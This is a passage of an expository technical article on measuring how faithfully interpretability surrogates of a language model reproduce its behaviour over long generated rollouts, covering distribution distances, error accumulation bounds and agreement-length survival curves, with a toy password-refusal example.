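# Measuring how closely a surrogate reproduces a language model's behaviour over full rollouts

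## Language models, surrogates and rollouts

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Interpretability researchers try to work out how these networks produce their output, but the networks are often too complex to study directly. Researchers therefore build a simpler model, called a surrogate, and use it to draw conclusions about the original, called the target model. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how closely the two models match. Researchers mostly measure the match one token at a time, on text that neither model wrote. In use, however, a language model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row, and each depends on the ones before it. Whether a surrogate still behaves like its target over that many tokens has to be measured separately.

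### How a language model produces text

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum gives the probabilities that make up the next-token distribution.

Suppose a story has reached the words "Asked for the password, the assistant", and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "refused", "hesitated" and "complied", with logits 1.61, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 5, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The logit gap, which is the difference between the two highest logits, is 0.22, small enough that a slight change to either logit could reverse their order.

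Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "refused". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "complied" about one time in ten. The logits are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the example gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02; at temperature 2 it gives 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Lower temperatures therefore bring sampling closer to greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, it excludes "complied".

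The same model can behave quite differently under different decoding settings, so anyone comparing rollouts has to state which settings they used. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which tests a method for merging parts of a prompt inside the model Llama-3.1-8B, reports three settings: greedy decoding, top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 at temperature 0.8, and sampling from the full distribution. In each case, the model receives 100 tokens of an encyclopaedia text and generates 100 more.

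To write more than one token, the model appends each sampled token to the prefix and computes a new distribution, repeating this until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The full continuation is a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

### What counts as a surrogate

Surrogates are older than language models, and *Faithful to What?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1995. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the classic form, in which someone fits a decision tree, a rule list or a sparse linear model to the outputs of a complex predictor, and a user can then reason with the surrogate instead of querying the original. *Faithful to What?* cautions that fidelity means agreement with the model's outputs, so a faithful surrogate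 may still miss what matters in the data. For someone auditing the model, agreement with its outputs is the right target, even where those outputs are wrong.

Surrogates for language models come in three main kinds.

**Replacement models.** A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform it at each position. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) approximate an MLP with a transcoder, a much wider MLP trained to give the same output with only a few units active, so that each active unit is easier to interpret. They built transcoders for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. *Circuit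 Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and calls the result a replacement model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library for finding such circuits, has worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers can also build a surrogate for a single prompt by freezing the original model's attention patterns and adding a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this local version can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the surrogate would match the original on any other text. Without the corrections, the two models' top tokens matched on only about half of the prompts.

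**Weight-sparse models linked to a dense one.** In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, which makes individual computations much easier to trace. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention block and every MLP. During training, they also run hybrids that are part sparse and part dense, and push the hybrids' output towards the dense model's. They call the bridge results preliminary.

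**Parameter decompositions.** In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into sums of simple (rank-one) matrices and look for the few that matter on a given input. Their target model has 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 of these pieces across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were used, and on average about 205 mattered at each position. The surrogate is the model run with only the selected pieces.

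### Fixed text and free running

Dunefsky and colleagues check a transcoder by inserting it into the model, running the modified model on a large dataset, and measuring how much the average next-token loss rises. Bushnaq and colleagues also report this loss, which is 2.71 for the target model and between 2.72 and 3.02 for the decomposed model, depending on which pieces they switch off.

Both checks use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure for question answering, in which the model receives the question and a prescribed answer as one string and makes a prediction at every position of the answer in a single pass. Even if the model would have written a different fifth token, its sixth prediction is based on the prescribed text. In a rollout, the model continues from its own fifth token, so an early difference can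 lead to later ones.

Teacher forcing takes little compute, involves no random draws, and allows two models to be compared position by position. It can also agree with free generation on some questions. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) studies a model that fills in characters at chosen positions instead of working from left to right, and compares rules for choosing those positions. The rules ranked in the same order under teacher forcing and in free generation. Free generation had no true text to score against, so the experimenters had a separately trained model score the finished samples. They also compared character frequencies with the corpus, in case degenerate text was earning good scores. Agreement on the ranking of decoding rules is also a weaker result than agreement on whether two models write the same things.

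There is little evidence about how surrogates behave in free running. Bushnaq and colleagues print generations side by side and judge them similar to the target's in most cases, but they do not quantify the similarity. The analyses that surrogates serve have a related limit with behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a lie kept up over several paragraphs. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the production of one specific token, and behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to summarise.

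### Three numbers for comparing distributions

Three imaginary surrogates each go wrong in a different way on the earlier password example, where the target's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| | refused | hesitated | complied | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Top two swapped | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | yes |
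| Too sure of refusal | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.11 | no |
| Almost never complies | 0.549 | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 | no |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the surrogate with its top two tokens swapped, that is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. Total variation also equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions, and it is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two models.

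KL divergence is the expected log ratio of two models' probabilities over samples from the first model. With the target *P* first and the surrogate *Q* second, it is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over all tokens. For the swapped surrogate it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. The value depends on which model comes first. For the surrogate that almost never complies, it is 0.37 with the target first and about 0.10 with the surrogate first. The larger figure comes from "complied", which the target produces one time in ten and the surrogate one time in a thousand.

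The flip rate is the share of positions at which the two models' most likely tokens differ when both are given the same prefix. Here there is one position, so the flip rate is either 0 or 1.

Which surrogate is worst depends on the measure. Only the swapped surrogate produces a flip, yet its KL divergence is the smallest of the three. Its total variation is the same as that of the surrogate that has almost lost the ability to comply. That second surrogate would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know how often the target reveals passwords, but neither the flip rate nor total variation identifies it as the worst.

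*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a figure close to a real flip rate. It compares the top tokens of a base model and a version of that model after reinforcement learning (further training on rewards), given the same prefix. The base model writes most of the text, and a decoder substitutes the other model's token at some of the points where they disagree. The decoder made substitutions at 4.0% of positions when all tokens were pooled and at 4.5% when the rate was averaged over responses, because pooling gives long responses more weight. In 38 responses examined more closely, 373 of 9,472 substituted tokens differed only in how the tokenizer had split the same text.

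Total variation extends from single tokens to whole rollouts. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines it for two parameter settings of one transformer, and the formula works for any two models that share a vocabulary:

TV = ½ × Σ | *P*(rollout) − *Q*(rollout) |, summed over all possible rollouts.

That sum has too many terms to compute directly for a real model. Bushnaq and colleagues' small target model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of 100 tokens. Any practical measure has to estimate the sum from samples or replace it with something easier to compute.

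### When a conclusion carries over

Researchers who use a surrogate need to know when conclusions about its behaviour also apply to the target. Barez and colleagues raise the harder question of how to tell whether a surrogate has learned the target's mechanisms or merely reproduces its outputs, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output by different routes, so the target may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the surrogate. Measuring agreement over rollouts cannot settle whether the mechanisms match, but it can reveal a mismatch, since a surrogate that behaves differently from its target is not computing the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly call their own reconstruction scores necessary but not sufficient.

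No surrogate matches its target everywhere, so its fidelity has to be judged for a particular purpose. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which concerns open models standing in for closed ones, defines a surrogate fidelity metric as a measure of how well a measurement on the surrogate predicts the same measurement on the target, and ties each metric to a particular dataset and claim. For example, a surrogate might be good enough for predicting how often the target refuses requests in English but useless for predicting what the target's code does.

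Four families of measure apply to whole rollouts:

- Agreement length counts how many tokens two greedy continuations of the same prompt share before they first differ.
- Divergence between continuation distributions asks how far apart the two models are in the range of things they might write, and how often they write each.
- Task-success parity compares how often the two models solve the same problems, whatever wording they use.
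- Judged equivalence hands pairs of continuations to another model, which decides whether they amount to the same behaviour.

### The self-agreement baseline

These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because two samples from the same model often differ. In the password example, two independent draws from the target pick the same token with probability 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. If each of ten consecutive tokens had that same chance of matching, two continuations would match on all ten about once in 5,900 tries. A perfect surrogate might therefore never reproduce a sampled continuation word for word.

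The self-agreement baseline measures how closely the target model matches itself across two runs. An evaluator runs the target twice on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of rollouts but different random seeds, and scores the second run as if it came from the surrogate. Greedy decoding uses no seeds, so the two runs should agree perfectly, though ordinary numerical changes can make them differ.

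A surrogate can score above the baseline, which is the target's agreement with itself. The target picks the same token as itself with probability 0.42. The surrogate that almost never complies matches the target with probability 0.45, and the swapped surrogate does so with probability 0.41. Under exact matching, a surrogate can score higher by being more predictable than its target, so a score well above the baseline can be as much a sign of difference as one below it.

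Small samples can also make a model seem to differ from itself. Ten draws from the target might give five refusals, four hesitations and one compliance, and ten more might give four, five and one. The estimated total variation between the target and itself is then 0.1, as large as the true distance to two of the imaginary surrogates. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders. If two designs differ by less than a single design varies between seeds, the difference cannot confidently be attributed to the design. *Distilling Sequential Computation* averages five runs for each of its sampled settings, which reduces the noise in its figures, but an average alone does not show how much runs of the same model vary.

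A tolerance, as distinct from a baseline, is the largest difference at which the surrogate still counts as equivalent to the target for a stated purpose. Researchers have to set it before they see the scores. A tolerance of 0.1 in total variation may be harmless in a study of writing style. In the password example, however, a surrogate that never complies would count as equivalent to a target that complies one time in ten.

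## How a surrogate runs on its own output

To compare rollouts, researchers need a surrogate that can generate text without running the target model. Some surrogates cannot do this because they need values computed by running the target on the same text. Surrogates that can generate text on their own still make small errors. Each layer passes its errors to later layers, and each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors also carry over from token to token.

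### Surrogates that depend on the target

Researchers call the surrogate for a single prompt a local replacement model. Its attention patterns, error corrections and the factors that rescale its activations all come from the target's run on that prompt.

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens. The local model gives exactly the target's distribution for token 21, and the researchers sample a token from it. To continue, they need an attention pattern and error corrections for position 21, which they can only get by running the target on the longer text. With these, the local model matches the target exactly again. Repeating this would produce a rollout, but every probability in it would come from the target, so the two models would agree perfectly however poor the transcoder was.

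A full replacement model takes only the prompt as input. It computes its own attention patterns and does not correct for the transcoder's errors. Some surrogates replace less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) introduces transcoder adapters, which run alongside a base model's MLPs and approximate only what fine-tuning changed in them.

Parameter decompositions are harder to classify. Bushnaq and colleagues use a separate network to decide, from the target's internal activations, which pieces of the weight matrices matter on a given input. Generating a rollout with only the selected pieces therefore requires running the target over the text so far before each new token. The tokens still come from the decomposed model, so its errors can build up, but the target keeps influencing which pieces the decomposed model uses.

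The selecting network is also bidirectional, so its choices at one position can depend on later positions. On fixed text, it could therefore use information about the token that the decomposed model is about to predict. In a rollout, that token does not exist yet. For this reason alone, a decomposed model could score better on fixed text than in a rollout. Keeping every piece avoids the problem but gives up the sparsity that makes the decomposition useful.

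### Errors passed from layer to layer

In a full replacement model, the first transcoder receives the same input as the MLP it replaces and returns a slightly different output. That output is added to the residual stream, the running sum of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. The next layer's attention and transcoder therefore receive an altered input, and the transcoder adds its own error. Attention also carries errors from earlier positions to later ones, even when the tokens are fixed. The logits then reflect errors from the whole network.

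Transcoders are poorly prepared for this, because researchers usually train them on activations from the unmodified target. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that the transcoder in their replacement model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which they used to get the 50% match in top tokens mentioned earlier, had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

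That 50% figure comes from prompts that Ameisen and colleagues selected because the target predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which filtered out "boring" tokens. Ordinary text contains many easy tokens, so the flip rate there would probably be lower. The selection also excludes every token the target gets wrong. The test covers only one token per prompt. Over a longer rollout with a constant flip rate of *f*, two greedy continuations would stay identical for *n* tokens with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten tokens at 50%.

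Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much depends on whether errors pass between layers. They trained transcoders for each layer of their four-layer target and tested them under three protocols:

- In the clean-input protocol, they replace every MLP, but each transcoder receives the activations that the original model computed.
- In the error-propagating protocol, they replace every MLP, and each transcoder receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier layers.
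- In the single-layer protocol, they replace one MLP at a time and leave the others alone.

A clean-input model cannot generate text on its own because it needs the target's activations at every step. A single-layer model can generate text without them, but most of it is still the target model. Only the error-propagating protocol tests a full replacement model as it would run in a rollout.

If a transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, all three protocols would give similar results. The table shows how much the average next-token loss rose above the target's. In the first two rows, the middle column shows the best result any transcoder achieved.

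| How the surrogate was trained | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating |
| Transcoders, errors propagating | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols |

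A rise of 0.18 means that the probability the surrogate gives the correct token is lower than the target's by a factor of about 1.2, on a geometric average. A rise of 2.9 means a factor of about 18. The same kind of transcoder can therefore look like a close match or a failure, depending on where its inputs come from.

Even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also compare the decomposed model's loss with the target's loss earlier in its training. With some pieces switched off at random, the decomposed model's loss was 0.13 higher than the fully trained target's. The target had reached that higher loss after about 27% of its training compute. A gap of 0.31 corresponded to 8% of the compute.

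All the transcoders in this experiment were trained to match the target's final output. Those trained one layer at a time were not exposed to errors from other layers, so they could not learn to compensate for them. Those trained with errors propagating learned to offset mistakes from earlier layers, which is why they did badly when those mistakes were absent. Training with propagated errors should therefore help a surrogate in rollouts, but it also makes each transcoder represent the MLP it replaces less faithfully. The parameter decomposition was more consistent, though the best transcoders beat it when their training and test conditions matched. These results come from a model with only four layers, and errors would pass through more layers in a deeper model.

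A smaller reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a closer output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to compare transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons. At first the pruned MLP did badly on both reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Its reconstruction error was larger than it would get by always returning the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to adjust the pruned MLP's output. This brought its KL divergence below the transcoders', although its reconstruction error stayed substantially higher. They found the same pattern in other models.

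The two rankings can differ because later layers do not use every part of an MLP's output equally, so a small error in one part can change the top token while a large error in another barely affects the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Their comparison may favour the neurons somewhat, because they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, whereas researchers usually train transcoders on reconstruction. KL divergence is still the more relevant of the two measures for rollouts, but a low value on given text does not show how the surrogate behaves when it continues from its own output.

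### Errors passed from token to token

Once a surrogate's rollout departs from what the target would write, the prefix may be unlike anything in the surrogate's training data, which makes another error more likely. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between the training text and the surrogate's own output.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analyse exposure bias as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings and then has to act alone. For a surrogate, the expert is the target model, and the recordings are the text on which the surrogate learned to match it. The question is how errors measured on the expert's text translate into errors on text the learner generates.

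Deriving a bound takes four steps. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions on text the target generated, and assume for simplicity that ε is the same at every position.

1. At any prefix, one can pair the models' random draws so that they pick different tokens only with probability equal to the total variation there.
2. The chance that two paired rollouts have separated before token *t* is then at most (*t* − 1)ε.
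3. While the rollouts are still identical, they contribute at most ε to the expected disagreement at token *t*. After they separate, the disagreement could be as high as 1. The expected disagreement at token *t* is therefore at most ε + (*t* − 1)ε, or *t*ε.
4. Adding this up over *T* tokens gives at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which is about half of *T*²ε.

If ε varies between positions, the total can reach *T*²ε, which happens when all the disagreement on the target's text falls on the first token. Arora and colleagues give the same upper limit for a different error measure, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. They also give a lower limit of *T*ε, which assumes that errors do not accumulate.

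The linear case applies when the surrogate predicts the target as well on its own text as on the target's. Swapping "about" for "approximately", for example, rarely affects what follows. The quadratic case applies when one early difference leaves the surrogate in a context where it predicts the target poorly from then on. This might happen to a surrogate trained mostly on English prose if its rollout switches to code. Total variation cannot exceed 1 per token, so quadratic growth cannot last. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows complete disagreement by token 100, and after that the total can grow only linearly.

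Recovery changes the calculation. Suppose the surrogate does badly for about *r* tokens after each separation and then returns to its usual error rate. Each separation then adds at most *r* to the total, which comes to no more than about (1 + *r*)*T*ε. The total grows linearly again, only faster. With ε = 0.001, the expected disagreement summed over a rollout is:

| | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
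| No accumulation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recovery after 10 tokens, upper bound | 5.5 | 11 |
| No recovery, upper bound | 125 | 500 |

All three rows have the same error rate on the target's text, so a check on that text could not tell them apart.

Even *T*ε is not a guaranteed minimum. If a surrogate gets stuck repeating a sentence, the target may also predict another repetition given the same text. The two models would then agree closely at each token, although the target might never have started repeating itself. Agreement on the surrogate's text therefore does not show that the target would have written it.

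How far an error spreads may also depend on the kind of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that errors in code tend to stay local, because most tokens depend on others nearby, while an early error in a poem can affect the whole work. The paper's bounds are weaker than this argument. They show that earlier errors make the chance of an acceptable output fall no faster than exponentially with length when dependencies are short-range, and at least exponentially when they are long-range, so both could fall at the same rate. The analysis also assumes that later tokens never undo an error. Majumdar measured how strongly tokens in five benchmarks depend on one another, but not how errors spread through them.

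Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate. Their learner was the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and their expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They gave the learner 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and let it extend each one to at most 512 tokens. The total error exceeded *T*ε by 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with sampling at temperature 1 and 25% with sampling at temperature 1.2.

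Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic because the excess rose roughly in proportion to length. The totals were still much closer to the linear case than to the worst case. An excess of 61% makes the total 1.6 times *T*ε, whereas the upper limit over 450 tokens is 450 times *T*ε. Arora and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2019), who found that language models can recover from their own errors. An excess this small is compatible with a good deal of recovery.

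The experiment also shows why loss on fixed text is a poor substitute for a rollout test. Across lengths, that loss correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on real text, but at only 0.40 with the average error on text the learner generated.

GPT-2 is old and small by current standards, and the fine-tuned copy only approximates the process that produced the original articles. The percentages may therefore not carry over to a surrogate for a modern model. But the method is easier to apply to surrogates, because the expert is the target model itself and researchers can run it on any text.

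### Whose text to compare the models on

**Target rollouts.** Researchers can generate text with the target and then run both models over it. This is still teacher forcing, but the text covers the situations the target gets into, which a standard dataset may not. This comparison also supplies the ε in the bound. Target rollouts are the best place to find behaviour the surrogate has lost. In the password example, the target complies one time in ten, so 500 rollouts give about 50 examples of what follows "complied". The surrogate that almost never complies would need 50,000 rollouts to produce as many. However, target rollouts do not show what happens when the surrogate continues from its own text.

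In a surrogate rollout, the surrogate writes the text and researchers run both models over it. These rollouts show whether the surrogate invents facts, falls into loops or reveals passwords that the target would protect. Comparing them with target rollouts directly measures how much error accumulates. If the average KL divergence, with the target first, is 0.05 per token on the target's text and 0.08 on the surrogate's, the excess is 60%. A low figure needs checking by reading the text or scoring it another way, because the target may also give high probability to continuing a loop. Some of the excess can come from the target, which may behave oddly on text it would never have written.

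**Shared prefixes.** Researchers can also give both models the same prefix and let each continue freely. This shows whether the models behave alike from the same starting point, even if one of them rarely reaches it on its own. Someone studying what happens after the assistant complies can put "complied" in the prefix and collect as many continuations from each model as they need. Running the target twice from each prefix gives the self-agreement baseline.

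Comparing the models from different prefixes can help locate a problem. Suppose researchers compare the two models' 50-token continuations from a point 200 tokens into the target's rollouts, and again from a point 200 tokens into the surrogate's. If the models match well when continuing the target's text but badly when continuing the surrogate's, the surrogate's earlier output is probably the cause. If they match badly in both cases, the surrogate may handle long contexts poorly. Tests that start only from the prompt cannot separate these explanations.

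Researchers can also vary how long the surrogate writes before they return it to the target's text. Returning it after every token is teacher forcing, and never returning it gives a full rollout. If they return it every 50 tokens, errors can accumulate only within each block. Majumdar analyses a similar procedure, in which a checker corrects the text at intervals, and shows that it can only reduce the effect of earlier errors. If agreement is high with blocks of 50 tokens but drops sharply with blocks of 200, results from the shorter blocks are weak evidence about longer rollouts.

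Comparing two models on shared prefixes doesn't measure how often each model would reach those prefixes on its own. Two models could behave identically once they have complied or refused, even if one complies a hundred times less often than the other.

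## How long greedy continuations stay identical

Agreement length is the number of tokens two greedy continuations share before they first differ. Measuring it takes little compute and no judgement about meaning. It is easy to misread, though, because even the same model run in two different number formats often produces continuations that soon differ.

### Finding the first difference

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, introduced the measure as the first divergent token metric. It takes three steps:

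1. Give the target a prompt and let it decode greedily up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. Feed the prompt and the target's continuation into the surrogate as one text. A single forward pass gives the surrogate's top choice at every position.
3. Find the first position where that choice differs from the token the target wrote. The agreement length is the number of continuation tokens before it.

Suppose the target writes "I cannot share the password", and the surrogate's top choices on that text are "I", "cannot", "reveal", "the" and "code". They first differ at the third word, so the agreement length is 2.

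The second step, teacher forcing, gives the exact answer here, although it is usually a poor guide to what a surrogate writes on its own. Until the first difference, the surrogate would have written the same tokens as the target, so it is given the same prefixes it would have produced itself. After "reveal", the surrogate's own text would have diverged from the target's, but those later positions don't affect the measure.

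The measure is symmetric for the same reason. If the models agree on two tokens and differ on the third, the result is the same whichever model generated the text.

Deiseroth and colleagues also define the share of divergent tokens, the fraction of positions where the two models' top choices differ. In the example, it is two out of five. This share is the flip rate on the target's greedy text, so it measures how often someone would have to correct the surrogate to keep it on that text. Swapping the two models' roles generally changes the share, because their greedy texts supply different prefixes after the first difference.

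The single pass can give a misleading result when the surrogate can see later tokens, as the selecting network in Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition can. Such a surrogate has to generate its continuation one token at a time.

The other case is when the two models are almost identical. During generation, a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, whereas a single pass recomputes them with slightly different rounding. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in two number formats and found that 59 of 100 continuations diverged. When they recomputed the deciding step from the whole text, the difference disappeared in 25 of the 59. Most surrogates make errors much larger than rounding, so this rarely matters. For a very close surrogate, it is safer to generate both continuations.

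### What perplexity misses

Deiseroth and colleagues designed the metric for compressed models, which are copies of a model with some weights removed (pruning) or stored less precisely (quantization). Developers usually check these copies by measuring their perplexity, *e* raised to the average next-token loss.

Two models can have almost the same perplexity and still have different greedy tokens at every position. To prove this, Deiseroth and colleagues take a model whose top two tokens are nearly tied everywhere and raise the probability of the second just above that of the first. This changes every greedy choice while barely changing the probabilities.

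Loss is more informative when the text is the target's own greedy output. If the surrogate prefers a different token, it gives the target's token a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The flip rate can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 means at most about 10% flips. But a high loss doesn't imply many flips. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens has a high loss even on its own greedy text, where its flip rate is zero.

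The experiments used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For each of 1,000 texts, the models received 100 tokens and the comparison covered the next 100. Deiseroth and colleagues used the 75th percentile of agreement length to summarise the results, because compressed versions differed most there. In one test they removed 0.1% of the weights from a single component, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. They could distinguish the two cases using agreement length, but using perplexity was no better than guessing.

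They also used agreement length to decide which parts of a model to compress. The table shows versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with weights stored in 8 bits. The benchmark score is an average over standard tests.

| Version | Mean agreement length | Perplexity | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.472 | 50.79 |
| All components, with special handling of extreme values | 36.1 | 5.505 | 50.81 |
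| 150 components, chosen by perplexity | 46.3 | 5.500 | 50.72 |
| 150 components, chosen by perplexity on the original's own output | 54.1 | 5.490 | 50.75 |
| 150 components, chosen by agreement length | 71.7 | 5.489 | 50.75 |

The last two versions have the same benchmark score and almost the same perplexity, but one matches the original's output for 54 tokens on average and the other for 72. The usual scores can therefore miss a difference of this size. The 72-token version was chosen by agreement length, so its lead on that measure is expected, and the table doesn't show that it is a better model.

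Heavier compression made the texts diverge much sooner. Deiseroth and colleagues removed three quarters of the larger model's weights, retraining it as they went. The best compressed model had a perplexity of 8.1, against 4.9 for the original, and its text matched the original's for only 5.5 tokens on average.

### From flip rate to survival curve

A survival curve shows what share of continuations are still identical after *n* tokens. Let *h*ⱼ be the probability that the models differ at token *j*, given that they have matched on every earlier token. The share still identical is then

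S(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

In *ROTE*, Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026) use this identity to explain why small networks can predict a repeating sequence of symbols well one step at a time and still fail to reproduce it in a rollout. The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, since each *h*ⱼ is conditional on the earlier matches. The mean agreement length is the sum of S(*n*) over all *n* ≥ 1.

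With a constant flip rate *f*, this reduces to the (1 − *f*)ⁿ used earlier, and the mean agreement length is (1 − *f*)/*f*.

| Flip rate | Mean agreement length | Identical after 100 tokens | Identical after 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 9% | about 10 | 0.008% | practically none |

A surrogate that picks the target's top token 99% of the time would reproduce fewer than one in a hundred 500-token outputs exactly, assuming a constant flip rate (the chance that it picks a different token at each step). Reproducing half of them would require a flip rate of about 0.14%.

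Real curves usually don't follow this formula, partly because flip rates differ between prompts. If half the prompts have a flip rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%. But about 30% of 500-token continuations would be identical instead of 0.7%, and the mean agreement length would be about 525 tokens instead of 99. The curve drops quickly at first as the difficult prompts diverge, then flattens because the prompts that still agree are mostly easy.

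Flips also cluster within a text, for instance in a passage where several wordings are about equally likely. At a given flip rate, clustering leaves longer stretches without flips, so more continuations should stay identical from the start.

Clustering has the opposite effect in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one keeps them up to the first disagreement. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) predicted how many drafted tokens the larger model would keep if disagreements were independent. The prediction was too high for all 43 pairs of models, by an average of just over two percentage points. After a disagreement, the next draft begins in the same difficult passage, where another disagreement is likely, whereas a continuation from a prompt doesn't start just after a disagreement.

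Du and colleagues' results show the flattening. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two number formats on 100 maths problems. Of the 100 pairs of continuations, 67 were still identical after about 50 tokens, 52 after 100 tokens, and 41 to the end. About 0.8% of the pairs that were still identical diverged at each token over the first 50 tokens, and about 0.5% over the next 50. Some outputs may have ended before token 100, which would make the second figure slightly too low.

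They also tried 50 harder problems, for which TinyLlama's outputs were more than three times as long. A constant rate fitted to the first set would predict that about 4% of these outputs would match to the end, but 44% did. The two sets contain different kinds of problem, so length isn't the only difference, but the gap is too large to trust an extrapolation from short outputs. An evaluator who cares about 1,000-token rollouts should measure the curve out to 1,000 tokens.

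### Continuations that never diverge

Some continuations still match when they reach the length limit. Deiseroth and colleagues record the limit as the agreement length of these continuations, which makes the mean depend on the limit. With a constant flip rate of 1%, the same pair of models would have a mean agreement length of 63 tokens with a limit of 100 and 98 tokens with a limit of 500. Means are therefore only comparable at the same limit, and a report should state how many continuations reached it. The median doesn't depend on the limit as long as more than half of the continuations diverge before reaching it.

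Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also works here. At each token position, the evaluator estimates *h*ⱼ by dividing the number of continuations that diverge there by the number that were still identical and running. Multiplying the values of 1 − *h*ⱼ gives the survival curve. A continuation that reaches the limit without diverging is included in the second number at every position up to the limit, but not after it.

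If the rate is constant, a simpler estimate is the number of divergences divided by the number of positions compared. With 63 divergences over 6,300 positions, the estimated rate is 1%.

If both models generate the same tokens and stop at the same point, they cannot diverge later. These complete matches should be reported separately from continuations that the length limit cut off. The end marker should count as a token, so that stopping early counts as a difference.

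Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, divide the agreement length by the length of the longer output, so a complete match scores 1. This helps when outputs vary in length, but agreement for the first 12 of 24 tokens scores the same as agreement for the first 500 of 1,000.

### Why the top token changes

Whether a surrogate flips a token depends on the target's logit gap and on the surrogate's errors. Du and colleagues give the exact condition. Let *z*(*v*) be the target's logit for token *v*, let Δ*z*(*v*) be the surrogate's logit minus the target's, and let *a* be the target's top token. Leaving ties aside, the surrogate picks a different token exactly when, for some other token *v*,

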